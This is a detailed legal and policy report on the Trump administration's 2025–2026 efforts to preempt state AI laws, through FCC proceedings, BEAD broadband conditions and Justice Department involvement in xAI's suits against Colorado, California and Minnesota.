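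The statement relies on ordinary conflict preemption. If a state forced a company to replace a true answer with a false one, and federal law banned the false answer as deceptive, the company could not obey both. It is difficult to find a state law that does this. An employer can often make hiring software less discriminatory by changing which facts it weighs, without telling anyone anything false, and Trump claimed only that Colorado's law "may" force false results. A policy statement would not settle the matter either, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

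The broadband condition looks like the weakest part of the order, because Commerce may need Congress's permission to impose it. Congress set the terms of BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate refused to add a condition about them. Defenders can answer that a failed proposal does not prove that existing law forbids the condition, and that the 2021 act gives Commerce some discretion over the leftover funds. Trump also told Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD networks, presumably because courts require a funding condition to serve the program's purpose. But the power to approve how a state spends broadband money is much narrower than the power to demand that it give up a law on hiring software. Commerce could still back down without defying Trump, because the order includes the words "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

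Trump's complaint that states "regulate beyond State borders" is close to an interstate commerce argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm is, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. The Court refused to strike down the law because it treated local and outside producers alike and its effects in other states were not enough to make it invalid.

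Under the case, the Task Force can still try to show that a state law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, and four justices would have let the pork producers proceed with such a claim. An AI developer with one model for the whole country might describe a heavier burden than a farmer who can raise some pigs separately for California. But the developer would have to prove that it could not adjust its product for one state.

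### Two FCC inquiries that began before the order

The attorneys general made their fullest legal argument in two FCC proceedings that predate the order and are separate from the disclosure standard it called for. In July 2025 the White House had asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with the agency's work. On September 30 the FCC opened an inquiry into barriers to wireline networks and proposed rules on barriers to wireless ones. Both mainly concerned local permits and fees. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, only one sentence of the wireline notice concerned AI. In it, the FCC asked whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit telecommunications service. In the wireless notice, the FCC asked the public for examples of such laws and "legal theories" for preempting them.

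Industry groups filed with the FCC first. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for telecommunications companies, wrote on November 18 mostly about permit delays and unreasonable fees, but also asked the FCC to consider state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit processing. INCOMPAS called this "targeted" because the FCC would not regulate AI models in general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, gave examples such as AI tools that find and repair network faults.

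The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, led by Weiser, answered on December 17 in *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* and others (2025). Nineteen states filed a similar answer, *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai’i* and others (2026), in the wireless proceeding on January 15.

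The main issue in both filings is section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars any state or local requirement that prohibits, or has the effect of prohibiting, a telecommunications service. The act defines telecommunications as sending information the user has chosen, unchanged, between points the user has chosen, as in a phone call. An "information service," by contrast, lets people generate, store, transform or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. The attorneys general argued that AI is plainly an information service, since a chatbot generates text and a shopping site's algorithm ranks products.

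The FCC has little power over information services. The attorneys general relied on *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which a federal appeals court let the FCC drop its own net neutrality rules but rejected its blanket ban on state ones. The court reasoned that the FCC cannot preempt state laws in areas it has no power to regulate.

That argument is strong against FCC preemption of laws on chatbots or hiring software, but it does not fully answer INCOMPAS. Section 253 applies to any state requirement that blocks telecommunications service, whatever its subject. If a state barred phone companies from using AI to route calls, the law might be open to challenge even though AI is an information service. For such cases, the attorneys general cited a 2008 appeals court ruling, *Sprint v. County of San Diego*, which held that a state or local rule must actually or effectively prohibit service, not just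 possibly do so, before Section 253 preempts it. The FCC had named no state AI law that met this test. The industry comments quoted in the filings describe useful AI tools but no state law that had stopped a company from using them.

The wireless filing also deals with section 332(c)(7), which limits how states and localities control the placement, construction and modification of wireless facilities such as cell towers. The attorneys general called it "blatantly unlawful" to stretch a provision about towers to cover AI regulation. They added that an agency sure of its authority would not need to ask the public for legal theories.

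More broadly, they argued that Congress would not have hidden so large a power in a telecommunications statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to block a federal rule requiring employees of large companies to get vaccinated against Covid or tested regularly. The attorneys general reasoned that so much software now includes AI that power over every state rule affecting AI would amount to power over the whole economy.

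The attorneys general gave the example of a lawyer who electronically files a brief full of court cases that an AI system invented. If the FCC could preempt state oversight of anything that uses AI, they wrote, it could stop a state court from disciplining that lawyer. Nobody had proposed this, and the example does not address INCOMPAS's narrower request. But it shows how much the FCC's wording could cover, since the notices did not define AI or name any law the agency might preempt. The attorneys general argued that this vagueness was unlawful, because an agency has to tell the public what it is proposing before it can act. Some commenters wanted broad preemption. The CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, suggested in the wireless proceeding that state requirements for AI audits or disclosures can work as indirect moratoria.

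Few Republicans signed the filings, although Regulatory Oversight took them as evidence of concern "across the political spectrum." Brown and Skrmetti were the only Republicans among the 23 attorneys general who signed in December, whereas 11 of the 36 who had signed the November letter to Congress were Republicans. Skrmetti was the only Republican who signed in January. Brown's absence may mean little, because four Democrats who had signed the first filing also didn't sign the second, which made nearly the same argument.

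### What the FCC did next

On June 25, 2026, the FCC proposed rules based on the wireline inquiry. Under the FCC's *Build America* (2026), a state or local government that took more than 120 days to process a permit application would presumably violate section 253, and permit fees would have to stay close to actual costs. The proposed rules do not cover AI laws, and the FCC left out its AI question when it summarized the 2025 inquiry. The agency took comments until September 21 and replies until November 5. The wireless proceeding does not appear to have led to any ruling on state AI laws either.

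The attorneys general got the result they wanted from the wireline proposal, but it is hard to attribute that to their filing. Permits and fees had been the FCC's main concern from the start, and one of its commissioners, Anna Gomez, had called the agency's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best" when the inquiries opened. The FCC also left open the possibility of acting against individual state requirements, which it said it was still evaluating.

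In June, Gomez raised another doubt that would matter if the FCC returned to AI. She pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) that section 253(d) lets the agency preempt a specific statute or regulation that breaks the rules, which seems to mean it must act case by case. On that reading, the FCC could not preempt state AI laws as a category and would have to show that each one blocks telecommunications service. Courts have not settled the point. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld FCC rulings against whole categories of local restrictions on network construction, but that was before the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright*, told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

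## The Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's AI law

The FCC left state AI laws out of its 2026 proposal, but on April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser. The suit concerned the Colorado AI Act of 2024, the only state law Trump had singled out in the December order. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

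### What the Act required of an employer

The Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Such discrimination included unlawfully disadvantaging people of one race, sex or other protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

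Suppose a Denver employer used AI software to rank 1,000 job applicants, half of them women, and the software recommended 200 men and 100 women for interviews. The software marked down applicants for gaps in their work history, which more women had because they had taken time off to raise children. Colorado's law would have required the developer to tell the employer how it trained the system and what risks of discrimination to expect. The employer would have had to tell applicants about the software, run a risk management program, assess the tool's impact and review it every year, duties that Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls "onerous." It would also have had to give rejected applicants its reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person.

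The imbalance would have been a reason to look into the software, and if work gaps did not predict job performance, the employer could have stopped counting them. The Act did not require the employer to interview equal numbers of men and women. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, the Act carried penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and only the state attorney general could enforce it, which made Weiser the person to sue.

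Trump had good reasons to pick this law. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty of care. The law also held companies responsible for unintended differences between groups, which lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025, Trump had ordered the federal government to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Act also had few defenders among Colorado's leaders. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations," and Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats later pressed the legislature to delay it, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). In August 2025, legislators moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026, but they could not agree on how to change the law.

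### From the lawsuit to the freeze

xAI sued on April 9, three months after the Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The department moved to intervene two weeks later and raised only equal protection. The same day, the parties asked the court to pause the case while Colorado reconsidered the law, StateScoop reported.

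On April 27, Magistrate Judge Chung granted a revised version of the request and barred Weiser from starting any enforcement of the Act, including investigations (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The freeze protects every company, not just xAI. It covers any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. It also covers violations of any replacement the legislature passed in that session. xAI did not have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules.

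Chung did not rule on whether the Act was constitutional. The order gives practical reasons for the pause, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and notes that xAI did not oppose it.

### Who ran the case, and why it was about equal protection

It is unclear whether the Task Force handled the intervention. The memo that created the unit, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives a seat to the Civil Division but does not list the Civil Rights Division, although the US Attorney General can add others. The Justice Department (2026) quoted the heads of both divisions when it announced the intervention but did not mention the Task Force, and it did not immediately answer when Axios asked about the connection. The Civil Rights Division probably led the case, since the complaint was entirely about discrimination and the department posted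 it on that division's section of its website.

The department used neither of the grounds Trump had named in the order, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations. No federal regulation of AI hiring tools obviously conflicted with the Act, and the Supreme Court's pork ruling had made a commerce claim difficult. xAI made a commerce claim anyway, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states.

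The department may also have relied on equal protection for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the US Attorney General join a private suit over denial of equal protection on account of race, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. An equal protection claim therefore gave the department an easy way to join the suit xAI had already filed.

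### xAI's free speech claim

xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. To comply with the Act, the company said, it would have to change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models. Colorado would thereby make it "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," in words that Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes from the complaint.

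The Supreme Court had already limited Colorado's power to apply discrimination law to speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that the state could not make a web designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. A chatbot's written answers are fairly comparable to those websites. But the Act applied to a general model like xAI's Grok only when it played a substantial part in a high-risk decision. A score that helps decide who gets an interview is more like a hiring practice than an opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech.

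The claim was more promising against the Act's disclosure rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and other contested content. A developer could argue that Colorado was similarly forcing it to give opinions on a disputed subject by requiring it to describe its product's risks of discrimination. But that argument would not have removed the duty of care, the part of the Act that xAI and the administration objected to most.

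### The department's equal protection claim

The department made two arguments, which Cooper and colleagues summarize as "compels discrimination" and "authorizes discrimination."

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments, not private employers, so the department had to show that Colorado was causing companies to discriminate. The department argued that a company liable for unintended disparities would protect itself by treating people according to race or sex. In the example above, the developer might add points to every woman's score until the software recommended equal numbers of men and women. That would discriminate against men, and on the department's theory, the state would have forced the developer to do it.

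The worry has some basis in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven. The city had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. But Colorado required reasonable care, not equal results, and the employer in the example could fix the problem by ignoring work gaps, without looking at anyone's sex. A court that accepted the department's theory in full would also cast doubt on the decades-old federal ban on hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the federal housing law, while warning against applying them in ways that lead to quotas.

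The department's second argument was that the Act permitted deliberate discrimination, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted companies' use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado could answer that the exemption affected only who applied. An employer could use AI to advertise a vacancy to more women engineers, but federal law would still forbid it to reject a man because he was a man. Still, the state was treating some uses of race and sex more favorably than others, and the Supreme Court has been increasingly hostile to that since it ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. This was probably the department's better argument, but winning it would have achieved less, because a court could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the Act.

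Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios when the department intervened. Because of the pause, Colorado did not have to defend the Act in court.

### A federal victory or an agreed pause

Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June that the Task Force had "won its first legal challenge." The dates give this some support. Weiser agreed to the freeze on the day the department intervened, and Polis signed a replacement law less than three weeks later. Legislators had failed to fix the Act in 2025, and StateScoop reported that they had not introduced a bill to rewrite it when the parties asked for the freeze. LawFuel, a legal news site, writes that the legislature then "accelerated" its replacement under time pressure and litigation.

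But Weiser had wanted a rewrite long before anyone sued. xAI's complaint (2026) quotes him calling the law "really problematic" in August 2025. A working group set up by Polis delivered a draft replacement in March 2026, and the legislative session was due to end in mid-May. According to Chung's order, xAI and Weiser made the original request for a pause without the department. The Democratic-controlled legislature, which had little reason to help the Trump administration, passed the replacement 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

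The evidence therefore fits an agreed pause better than a victory for the administration. Weiser gave up the power to enforce a law that had not yet taken effect and he expected the legislature to replace. The lawsuit may well have hurried the legislators, and the administration saw the end of a law it disliked, but it got no ruling it could cite against another state. Weiser's one real concession was to let the freeze also cover the replacement law before he could know what it would contain.

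### The replacement law and the case in late 2026

Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It deals mainly with informing people about automated decisions and letting them respond. Developers must give documentation to the companies that use their systems, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The Denver employer would have to tell applicants about its software and give more information to those it turned down. Those applicants could also correct wrong data about themselves. EPIC, an advocacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the bill removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of the claims moot.

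The legislature left important details to Weiser, such as when software "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review." His office proposed rules on August 11 and had to adopt them before January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. At a hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months.

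The lawsuit appears to have stayed on hold through the autumn, with no ruling on the constitutional claims. If Colorado adopts its rules by the end of December, xAI will have to ask for an injunction by late January. Until two weeks after the court rules on that request, companies can break the new law without risking enforcement by the attorney general. If xAI never asks, which Chung's order does not address, the state would probably have to return to court to end the freeze. Weiser's last term ends in January, so a successor will decide how hard to defend the new law.

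### xAI against California and Minnesota

Two other state attorneys general fought xAI in court instead of agreeing to a pause, and both kept their laws in force. In December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over Assembly Bill 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues. California's law was easier to defend than Colorado's because it requires companies to disclose information about their data and does not make them responsible for what their models do.

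The Minnesota case is a better test of federal help. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. Website and app owners can face penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI complained that they are liable even if they don't know what a user has made. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the court should grant an injunction.

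The court refused the injunction on September 4. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), it found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's wait of almost three months before suing suggested it did not fear serious harm. The attorney general had resisted a company the Justice Department supported, and the state won the first round. But the refusal did not end the case, and few state AI laws are as popular as this one, which passed with a single vote against it.

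### What the rest of the order had produced

The Task Force does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against any state by late 2026. Suing alone would be harder than joining xAI, as Jung pointed out, and each suit can deal with only one law. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Justice Department formed another AI task force in November, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. How the two groups relate is unclear.

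Jung reported that by June 22 the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws or its notice on withholding broadband money, both due by March 11. The delay also held up the FCC's proceeding on a national disclosure standard. At the end of June, the head of the agency that runs the BEAD program promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed funds, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). It is unclear whether the list or the notice was published later in the year.

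Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its Act before the FTC proposed the policy statement that names it. The repeal leaves the statement without its main example, though the FTC could apply the same reasoning to another state's law on discrimination.

That autumn, the administration used broadband money against state laws on internet service, not AI. California would be unable to enforce its internet regulations for 14 years if it accepted a $1.42 billion BEAD grant for building networks, according to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. California took the money but disputed the conditions. The state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its rules on which phone companies must serve everyone in their area, Neenan (2026) reported on November 3 in *California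 Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. A court ruling on those conditions could help show whether Commerce may attach similar ones for AI laws.
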